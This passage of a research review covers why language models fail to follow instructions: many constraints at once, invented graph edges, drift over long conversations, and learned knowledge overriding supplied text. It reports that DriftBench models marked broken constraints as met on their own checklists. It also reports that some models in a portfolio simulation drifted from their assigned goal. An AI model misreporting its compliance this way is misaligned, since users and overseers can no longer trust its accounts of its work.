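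Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on requests with one to twelve constraints. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". GPT-5.5 met every constraint at least half the time until there were seven. Claude 4.7 Opus dropped below half at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

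Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, except when the constraints depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If failures were fully independent and every model had that 41% rate, the second figure would be below 0.1%. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging across models, because a model that meets each constraint 80% of the time would meet all eight in 17% of its answers, while a model at 40% almost never would. Some failures had little to do with the constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

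The same compounding appears with as few as two or three constraints if each one is hard. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested 14 models on constraints such as placing a keyword at an exact position in the text. On average, the models met every constraint in 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, although their success rate on individual constraints stayed roughly the same. Models did much better on requirements such as keeping a persona, meeting 90.6% of them, but they met the full set in only 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20 such requirements.

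In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
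| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The percentages are the share of essays that obeyed every rule. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably at 40 rules as it did at 10, about 77% of its essays would have been perfect. The actual figure was 24%, so having more rules to break doesn't fully explain the drop. The model must also have followed individual rules less reliably, possibly because dozens of required words are hard to fit into a short essay. Rewriting the rules as a bulleted list, a table or ordinary prose did not prevent the drop.

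Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to remove such interactions by asking a model to replace certain words with others in a meaningless text, where one replacement doesn't affect the next. GPT-4o mini, an old model, could follow about 37 or 38 replacement rules with 95% accuracy. That fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Kutomanov also reviews IFScale, a 2025 test that asked models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of them, and when many words were required, most errors were omissions.

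Not every test shows a steep decline. *LIFT* (2026) varies the number of constraints per section of a document and measures whether a model meets a given one. Constraints elsewhere in the document hardly affected Kimi K3. Each step up in density lowered the score by about 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and by 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. These losses are per constraint, so even a small one can add up across a whole document.

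Models also have difficulty meeting constraints in tasks other than writing. *ConstraintBench* (2026) tests whether models can solve optimisation problems directly. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the constraints in 65.0% of cases, though those solutions were close to optimal.

### Constraints that the prompt never stated

Omissions are easy to detect in a writing task because a program can search for the missing word. Invented constraints are harder to detect, but a graph colouring task can reveal them. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. The task is to give each vertex one of a fixed number of colours so that no two joined vertices share a colour.

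Suppose Alice is friends with Bob, Bob is friends with Carol, and friends must not wear the same colour. Two colours are enough, because Alice and Carol can wear red and Bob can wear blue. If a model invents a friendship between Alice and Carol, the problem becomes impossible with two colours. Each invented friendship adds a constraint, so it can make a solvable problem unsolvable but can't make an unsolvable problem solvable.

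In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave such problems to six reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Grok 3 Mini Beta, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. Each prompt listed every edge and presented the problem either as a numbered graph or as friends choosing shirts for a party.

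The models made almost no mistakes on graphs with four vertices and two colours. The main test had 500 graphs with eight vertices and four colours, and the researchers gave each model every version of each problem five times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the solvable numbered graphs and more than 20% of the solvable shirt problems wrong, while o3-mini at high effort made no errors on the numbered graphs. For nearly every model, the usual mistake was to answer that a solvable problem was impossible.

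Heyman and Zylberberg searched the models' chains of thought, or their explanations where the chain of thought was hidden, for edges missing from the prompt. They then checked whether those edges would have made the problem impossible. On numbered graphs, invented edges would have justified 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 wrong verdicts of "impossible", but only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at low effort. On the shirt problems, they would have justified 15 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These counts are probably low, because the search could miss invented edges. Models also invented edges in many problems they answered correctly. Sometimes the model corrected the mistake, and sometimes the extra edge did not affect the answer.

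With vertices numbered 0 to 7, models most often invented an edge between 6 and 7, and next most often one between 5 and 6. In the shirt problems, they most often invented a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people on the list. The researchers generated the graphs at random, so those edges were no more likely than others to be missing.

A chain of thought may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the team also tested causation using final answers alone. They generated 400 solvable graphs with many edges, and another 400 that had no edge between vertices 6 and 7 and would become unsolvable if one were added. If models tend to invent that edge, they should fail more often on the second set, and nearly all the models did. The share of wrong verdicts that an invented edge could explain also rose sharply for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Grok 3 Mini at low effort, the models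 for which it had been low before.

The problems in the second set might also be harder for other reasons, because every valid colouring has to give vertices 6 and 7 the same colour. Renumbering the vertices of the same graphs would be a better test, since it would change which edge the model is likely to invent without otherwise changing the problem.

A larger test with twelve vertices and six colours gave similar results for o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at high effort. Both models wrongly declared a few solvable problems impossible, and the edge they most often invented was again between the two highest-numbered vertices.

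Heyman and Zylberberg had earlier suspected that the models were bad at searching through possible colourings. But when they held the number of edges fixed, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on graphs that are harder to colour without backtracking, which counts against that explanation. They now suggest that models may confuse what the prompt says with what they wrote in their own reasoning, and may mix up items late in an ordered list, though neither suggestion has direct support yet.

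The six models date from 2024 and 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models handle easy colouring problems well but do worse on larger ones, with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro the last to decline. It attributes the failures to colours spreading incorrectly through the graph, so it is unclear whether current models still invent edges.

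### Listing the constraints before solving

One possible remedy is to make the model write down the problem before solving it. Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, propose a two-stage prompt. The model first lists the entities, the quantities that can change, the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and the constraints, without proposing a solution. It then plans using only that list. For a medication schedule, the list would include the drugs, the times of earlier doses and the minimum gap between doses.

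In Hao and colleagues' terms, the list is a written version of *Ĉ(q)*. A user or a program can compare it with the prompt and spot a missing exclusion or an extra edge before the model uses the list to answer. This makes the list worth asking for even if writing it does not make the model more accurate.

The evidence that it does is thin. Kumar and Rana compared their method with ordinary step-by-step prompting on planning tasks and logic puzzles, and rated constraint violations as "low" for their method and "medium" for the alternative. They chose the examples and did the rating themselves, using verbal labels instead of counts.

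Vasileva tested a related idea more carefully by asking three models to plan before writing and comparing them with the same models given an equal token budget and no planning instruction. Planning did not consistently raise the number of constraints the models could handle, and for GPT-5.5 that number fell from eight to seven. Asking a model to check and revise its answer raised the number by only one or two, as did taking the best of five attempts. Five attempts helped less than they should have because the models tended to repeat the same failure.

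The two results may not conflict. Vasileva's constraints concern the form of a text, such as its word count, and a model can state a word count correctly and still miss it. Kumar and Rana's tasks require the model to keep track of a changing situation, where a written record is more useful. Reasoning in general still seems to help with constraints on form. Xu and colleagues found that turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's success rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, but made its responses seven to nine times as long. Models that already reason at length may gain little from being told to plan as well.

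Other changes to the prompt may be worth trying first. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built on instructions for AI agents, recommends splitting a long set of instructions into smaller tasks. Kutomanov also cites a 2026 study by Mittal in which repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored adherence to 90–100%.

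## Losing instructions over a long conversation

A developer might write "Always reply in French" in a system prompt and find that the model does so for a while, then slips into English, even though the instruction is still in its context. Researchers use the term *instruction drift* for cases where a model follows an earlier instruction less closely as a conversation or task goes on.

There are two main explanations for why a model stops following an instruction over a long conversation. The instruction may lose influence just because more text follows it, or the later text may lead the model away from it through new requests or examples of different behaviour. Repeating the instruction should largely fix the problem if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, those requests and examples can still influence the model after a reminder.

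### Attention decay

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to respond with lots of joy, and the other to reply in French. To test the French-speaking copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the other copy's latest message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the reply, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French.

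In 200 conversations, two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, now a very old model, talked to each other, each given a system prompt from a set of 100. The model drifted significantly from its own instruction within eight rounds and gradually took up the other copy's.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention was the cause. A network has many attention heads, which weigh the earlier tokens in parallel. In 12 conversations with the smaller LLaMA2-7B, they added up the weight that one head gave to the system prompt, and this total fell as the conversation went on.

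The simplest reason to expect a fall is dilution. If a model weighed all tokens equally, a prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* others would receive the share

$$\frac{P}{P+t}.$$

A 200-token system prompt would have 50% of the attention after 200 further tokens, 10% after 1,800 and 1% after 19,800.

The measured attention stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas equal weighting predicts a smooth decline with every token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own text stays close to what came before, while a user's message can introduce something new. They prove a version of this for a simplified network.

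Their remedy, *split-softmax*, increases the system prompt's share of attention. Let $\alpha_{t,i}$ be the weight on token *i* when the model has *t* tokens in its context, and let $\pi(t)$ be the sum of these weights over the system prompt. Split-softmax replaces each weight with

$$\alpha'_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(t)^k}{\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt,}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi(t)^k}{1-\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

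where *k* lies between 0 and 1. The new weights still sum to one. With *k* = 1 nothing changes. With *k* = 0.5, a system prompt that had 1% of the attention now gets 10%, and the share of everything else falls from 99% to 90%.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before user messages and with *classifier-free guidance*, which computes the model's predictions with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods made LLaMA2-chat-70B less accurate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the team compared them at the same loss of accuracy. Split-softmax generally offered the best trade-off, though it did better than repetition only early in the conversation and worse later. Guidance worked well in the first round but not in extended conversations.

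These results don't establish that falling attention causes drift. Extra attention to an instruction could improve adherence whatever had made it fall.

### How quickly a prompt fades

A more direct test is to change the prompt and see how much difference it makes later. But different prompts normally lead to different conversations, so a later difference may come from the conversation rather than from a lasting effect of the prompt. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) avoids this problem. It puts the same human-written passage after two different prompts and compares the network's internal states as it processes the passage, so any difference between the states must come from the prompts.

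The difference shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt and α is the decay exponent. If all tokens were weighted equally, the prompt's share would shrink with α = 1. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At α = 0.6, a tenfold increase in *t* reduces the difference to about a quarter, compared with a tenth at α = 1. In untrained networks, α was about 0.2 to 0.5, so training made the prompt's influence fade faster.

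The rate hardly depended on how much the prompts differed. In the last measured layer of a trained 160-million-parameter model, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for two sentences that differed by one word.

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the difference, $\delta(t)$, for a network with *L* layers:

$$\delta(t)\le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

The constant *C* depends on the network. The proof assumes that attention scores stay within fixed limits and that certain internal values don't get too close to zero. The logarithmic factor allows for later tokens that pass on information from the prompt. Because *t* eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm, the difference must approach zero. If two conversations contain the same text after the prompt, the prompt's effect on the next token therefore approaches zero as the conversations get longer.

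For trained models, this limit applies only at enormous lengths because their attention is very uneven. When a prompt gets far more weight than other tokens, its share of attention takes far longer to shrink. In the early layers of the 160-million-parameter model, the bound becomes informative only when *t* is much larger than ten million times *P*. For a 30-token prompt, that is more than 300 million tokens, while Xiang's measurements stop at 2,048. The theorem therefore neither predicts the measured exponents nor conflicts with them.

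Xiang found better evidence that dilution matters by boosting attention to the prompt by an amount that grew with the length of the text. In the same model's last measured layer, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equal boost to the start of the passage lowered it only to 0.53. Dilution therefore seems to weaken prompts in these networks, but the largest had only about 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the passages were unrelated to the prompt.

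In a real conversation, a prompt also influences later output through the text the model has already written in response. When the models wrote freely, a classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text after 512 tokens in over 80% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, although smaller details of the prompt had become undetectable. When a model follows an instruction to write in French, each French sentence makes another more likely, which helps keep the output in French. The same process could work against the instruction once some English has appeared.

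### Models that can repeat the rules they break

Simple forgetting does not seem to explain why models lose instructions over a long conversation. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, Han (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores declined on five of nine kinds of task as conversations grew longer. Yet when asked to repeat an earlier instruction, the model did so perfectly in 61% of cases and came close in most of the rest.

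Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested this with newer models. His benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints and a list of forbidden moves. Seven models wrote research proposals under four conditions:

- The model wrote one proposal in a single turn.
- The model had six turns, and the user mostly just said "Continue."
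- The model had six turns, and the user pressed for changes such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component."
- The user applied the same pressure, but the model had to go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof made a copy of the conversation and asked the model to restate the brief. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate, and nearly all of the shortfall came from replies that hit an output limit. The table shows how often a model under pressure could restate the constraints but still wrote a final proposal that did not fully follow them.

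| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The judges differ so much partly because the measure is strict. A proposal fails even if it only stretches one constraint, and 91% of the failures Opus found as judge were of this kind. The rates also include constraints that a model would have missed in a single turn.

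The change in average adherence is a better measure of the conversation's effect. On a scale of 0 to 4, average adherence fell from 3.77 for single-turn proposals to 3.45 under pressure with Opus as judge, and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 gave lower scores in both conditions, but the drop was about a third of a point with either judge.

In 486 checks of individual constraints, human raters found 27 outright violations and the AI judge found none. By the human count, the share of proposals with a violation rose from 7.7% in a single turn to 36.6% under pressure. The raters, three volunteers and Kruthof himself, did not know which model or condition had produced each proposal.

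The number of turns explains little of the drop in adherence. Six turns of pressure lowered adherence by about 0.33 points more than six turns of "Continue", and adjusting for the length of the proposals hardly changed the difference. Much of the drop came early. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell short in 42.1% of pressured runs after the first turn, 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth.

A model that can restate a constraint when asked may still have given it too little weight while writing, because a request to list the constraints directs attention to them in a way that a request for more novelty may not. DriftBench's results rule out simple forgetting, but they leave open whether the model paid too little attention to the brief or prioritized the latest request over it.

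Giving the latest request priority could sometimes be reasonable, since a user who asks for another component may accept a larger budget. But the models openly renegotiated the constraint in only 2 of the 282 departures that Kruthof examined. The prompt also asked for a checklist of constraints. The models listed 229 of the broken constraints, marked 223 of them as met and flagged none as broken.

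### Later text that competes with the instruction

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. They took tasks with automatic graders, such as coding and mathematics problems, and turned them into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The final requirements match the original task, so the original grader still works. These conversations also contain old requirements that the model must discard, unlike tests that only reveal a task's details over several turns.

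All eight models did much worse in these conversations. They completely solved between 57.6% and 64.0% of the tasks when they received the final task in a single message, but between 18.4% and 26.4% after conversations with the most changes.

To test whether length was responsible, the researchers wrote control conversations with the same number of turns and user messages of similar length. The user gave the whole task in the first turn and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score in these controls was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 when the requirements changed. The extra turns alone therefore account for about 14% of the loss. Dilution could matter more in conversations of tens of thousands of tokens, which this control does not test.

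A second result is harder to explain by dilution. In another comparison, a single model scored 0.367 on conversations with changing requirements. Supplying the exact final requirements just before the answer raised its score to 0.549, still well below its single-message score of 0.778. No later text had diluted these requirements, so the remaining loss most likely came from the old conversation, which was still in the context.

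A model can also imitate an earlier transcript. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, told them to maximise profit, and sent them a stream of messages urging them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini drifted towards cutting emissions, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to maximising profit for 30 steps.

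The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, although both had resisted the same pressure in their own runs. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The system prompt was about equally far back in both tests, so distance alone can't explain the difference. But the takeover test used only one GPT-4o-mini transcript, and some models may have misunderstood whether they had to sell the shares they inherited.

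*IHDec* (2026) gives a similar account of conflicts over formatting. It reports that models followed system instructions least well when users had contradicted them twice in a conversation, and it largely attributes this to earlier turns that reinforced the user's preferred format. A model's own mistakes may have a similar effect. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares models that see the full history with models that see a verified record of the current state over 100 turns. It adds to the evidence that a model's earlier replies can harm its later reasoning.

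### Drift in coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions with coding agents, some thousands of steps long. They copied the conversation at several points and, in each copy, asked the model unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model typically replies that it has no preferences, but after a coding session it may answer "Python". An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant style.

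As a control, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Text from unrelated sessions lowered scores about as much as text from the same session, so the kind of text mattered more than its length.

Ding and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions. The change was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. Gradual dilution would have made the change grow, though the first checkpoint could come after a lot of text.

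This result concerns the model's default style, which is not quite the same as following an instruction. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The gap averaged 0.165 points across all sessions with the main judge, and judges from five model families disagreed even about its direction. Susceptibility varied widely among newer models. Claude Opus 5 showed a gap of 1.20 points, while GPT-6 showed almost none.

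The consequences were clearer in a test that a program could score. The researchers asked for a single command-line instruction with no introduction or formatting. After the representative session, the four Anthropic models they tested often failed to comply, even though the request came last in the context. Newer models mostly did well on strict formats, so this failure may already be less common.

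### Reminders and checkpoints

Repeating an instruction helps, but it usually isn't enough. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which four models played a student with ADHD talking to a friend. AI judges rated the student's symptoms after every four turns on a scale of 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by turn 28.

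| Intervention | Reduction in the rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full description of the student | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Corrections for specific behaviours | 87% | 18.9 |

For the last of these, a separate model identified the symptoms that had faded and wrote new instructions to restore them. That model used the judges' ratings on the same 18 items that made up the final score, so part of the method's advantage may come from targeting those items. Giving reminders only when a monitor detected drift worked no better overall than giving them on a fixed schedule.

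Reminders may help more than the smaller effects suggest, because each one was visible to the model for only one reply and the judges rated two replies at a time. Leins and colleagues did not test reminders that stay in the conversation.

Checkpoints had mixed results in DriftBench. Going back over the brief twice lowered the rate of broken constraints from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, and made no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as judge, the rate fell from 98.7% to 86.8%. Many of Sonnet's proposals hit an output limit, and among those that did not, the rate fell from 100% to 55%. Kruthof recommends checking the proposal itself against the constraints, because a model may break constraints it has just repeated.

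In the coding sessions, an exchange of about 78 tokens restored the usual assistant style in nearly all the models. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed one correctly formatted reply. On other strict formats, the same exchange improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, no more than a similar exchange that did not mention the assistant's identity. The interruption may therefore matter more than the reminder's content.

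### Changing the history or the attention

Long-running agents often compress their history to save space. In *ContextEcho*, 169 compressions changed the style score by an average of only 0.03 points. Zhang and colleagues also found little benefit. A rolling summary scored 0.354 and another form of compression 0.392, compared with 0.367 for the full conversation. A summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement, and the model must then work out which one applies.

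Their own method keeps a separate list of the current requirements, removes anything the user has withdrawn, and places the list near the end of the context. This raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. But the team found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary recap that used the same amount of computation, so the list itself may not be responsible for the gain.

Shortening the conversation history can also remove the instruction itself. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that gives the model only the earlier turns that seem relevant and keeps lasting instructions in a separate memory. Without that memory, its score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. The likely reason is that the instructions were no longer in the context.

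Adjusting attention can have large effects on small models. Xiang told a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. Mildly boosting attention to the prompt raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, various boosts raised the share from 84% to between 94% and 100%. The boost also made the models repeat the instruction in their output. In eight-turn conversations, a boost that grew with the conversation's length helped no more than a constant one of the same average strength.

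These methods require access to the model's internal calculations, which people who use a model through a company's website or programming interface don't normally have. Classifier-free guidance also runs the model twice for every token. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small add-on to approximate this guidance in one pass and keeps 96–99% of the model's normal speed, but speed alone doesn't make the method effective in long conversations.

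### Which explanation fits which result

Dilution best explains Xiang's experiments, because the later text did not contradict the prompt and increasing attention to the prompt restored much of its influence. The early experiment with two chatbots fits both explanations. Attention to the system prompt fell, but each chatbot was also reading more and more replies written under the other's instruction, and began to follow that instruction.

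Competing text is a better explanation than length where conversations of similar length had different results. Results differed between pressure and "Continue" in DriftBench, between changing and unchanging requirements, and between coding sessions and filler. The transcripts inherited from GPT-4o-mini also support this explanation. In these cases, a long context alone did not cause most of the loss, and a reminder does not remove the competing text.

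The two causes probably also reinforce each other, since contrary text should more easily outweigh an instruction that gets a smaller share of attention. Testing this would require varying the conversation's length and content separately in a current large model, with lengths from a few hundred tokens to many thousands.

A user who has changed a request several times is probably safest starting a new conversation with the final requirements in one message. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this worked much better than adding the same requirements to the end of the old conversation.

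## When learned knowledge overrides the supplied text

Supplied text competes with what the model learned in training, as well as with other text in the context. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave Llama 4 Scout a set of facts that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and told it to keep every value exactly as given. The model wrote 1620, the real date. Its sentence was true but misreported the input, so it was a context inconsistency.

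People often supply a document because a model's learned knowledge is missing or out of date. If that knowledge overrides the document, the answer contains the information that the document was meant to replace.

### Copying and recall inside the network

A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The heads in an attention block can copy information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block works on one token position at a time and supplies many of the facts stored in training. Both blocks add their output to a running total, so the total after layer *l* is

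$$x^{l}=x^{l-1}+a^{l}+m^{l},$$

where $a^l$ comes from the attention block and $m^l$ from the feed-forward block. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a score for every possible next token. The difference between two scores sets the odds between the tokens:

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}=e^{\,s_A-s_B}.$$

If a document credits Google with the iPhone, an attention head that copies "Google" and a feed-forward block that supplies "Apple" both contribute to the model's next-word scores. The model favors the name with the larger combined contribution. Similarly, a familiar solution can outweigh the changed word in an altered puzzle.

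Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied the conflict between learned knowledge and supplied text with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a very old model, favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts, and the attention blocks contributed more to that answer's lead over the true one than the feed-forward blocks did. The most active heads all attended to "Google", and those that favoured "Apple" worked mainly by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple".

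The researchers then multiplied the attention that a few of these heads gave to the false answer, which made the true answer considerably stronger. More attention to a piece of text therefore doesn't always make a model more likely to follow it, because some heads suppress copying of the text they attend to.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings but found a flaw in the data. Even without the false statement, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so many of the prompts did not create a conflict between the supplied text and what the model had learned. The findings still held after they removed the prompts the model got wrong.

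These results held less well elsewhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head contributed heavily to copying, while many heads contributed to favouring the true answer. The false answer's score also dropped markedly when the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question, so part of the original effect probably came from simple repetition. Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and the intervention did not work on subjects that were rare in the data.

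Other researchers have instead made models rely more on the supplied text. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes earlier work that rescaled individual attention heads to get more answers from the context. *ReDeEP* (2024) strengthens heads that copy from the document and weakens feed-forward layers that add stored facts.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirms that changing the strength of attention heads changes the proportion of true and false answers, but notes that studies disagree about what each component does. They may disagree partly because these roles are not fixed. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a head that steers answers towards the context can start to steer them towards learned knowledge when the conflict between the two changes slightly, so adjusting a single head is not a reliable fix.

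### FaithEval

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) used 4,900 problems to test whether 18 models would follow the supplied text over their learned knowledge. They told the models to answer using only that text, which came in three kinds.

| Supplied text | Problems | Expected answer | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: lacks the necessary detail | 2,400 | "unknown" | 13.6 to 68.4 points below accuracy on the original text |
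| Inconsistent: two documents disagree | 1,500 | "conflict" | 89.4% on average for GPT-4 models, 5.8% for Phi-3 models |
| Counterfactual: supports a false claim | 1,000 | The false claim | 47.5% for GPT-4o |

The counterfactual problems are the most direct test of learned knowledge against the context. They pair school science questions with passages containing false claims, such as that wood is magnetic. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With one, it chose the passage's answer less than half the time, although people found that answer for 95% of a sample of the questions.

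Failures on the other two tasks can have several causes. A model that fails to answer "unknown" may have used learned knowledge, or it may have guessed from a related detail in the text. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer "conflict" when sources disagreed also lowered its accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85%.

All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers still use the benchmark, though *Thomson* (2026) includes only the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks.

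### Newer models

Newer models usually follow a supplied text when the task is simple. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, many of them about the makers of films and books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Without the sentence, they answered only 52% and 62% of the questions correctly, so there was often no correct knowledge for the sentence to override. But both models still gave the false answer 98.7% of the time on the third of the questions that covered the most popular subjects.

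The models adopted the false answer less often when they had already answered the question. Jeripity Venkata had each model answer first, then told it that a new source disagreed and supplied the false sentence. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the obscure subjects but only 71.0% of the popular ones. Learned knowledge seems to have more influence once the model's own answer is in the context.

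Kochelka and colleagues also found little sign that learned knowledge overrides the supplied text, despite the example of the battle. Nine open-weight models turned lists of facts into sentences in four languages, and an AI judge rated their faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.49 for true facts and 4.44 for versions with the names, places or dates swapped. Telling the models to treat the list as authoritative changed the average by about 0.01.

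Even that small gap may come from the judge. Relative to human raters, Kimi K3, the main judge, favored the true versions over the false ones by more than the gap itself. A less accurate judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, put the penalty for false facts at 0.177 points instead of 0.049. The test may also understate the problem, because a model can't override a claim with knowledge it doesn't have. The facts concerned local Czech and Slovak subjects, and even the best model told true, false and fictional lists apart only 54% of the time.

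GPT-5.2 did worse on a harder test. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to rely only on a passage, explain their reasoning and choose from four answers. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim than when it agreed with what the model had learned. One of their examples is that a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

Conflict between the passage and learned knowledge made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. This may explain why the newer results differ. Repeating a name from a short false sentence is close to copying, while explaining an absurd passage and choosing an answer gives learned knowledge more chances to affect the result.

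### Reasoning from a passage

A reasoning model's chain of thought can also depart from a passage even when the passage supports the final answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this in small reasoning models in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. They call a step faithful if the supplied text supports it, which is not the same as chain-of-thought faithfulness.

They used three measures, each with an AI judge. The first is the share of answers that the passage supports. The second is the share of chains of thought in which every sentence is faithful. The third applies the same test only to the sentences that matter most for the answer, which the researchers identified by removing steps. On questions about news articles, the results were:

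| Model | Faithful answers | Fully faithful chains | Faithful key steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.4% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0% | 28.4% | 52.9% |

The second measure is strict because even a long chain fails if one sentence is unfaithful. When the DeepSeek model reached a correct answer, 21% of the sentences in its chains were unfaithful, compared with 41% when it was wrong. Some of these sentences may come from misreading the passage, so the figures don't show how often learned knowledge was responsible.

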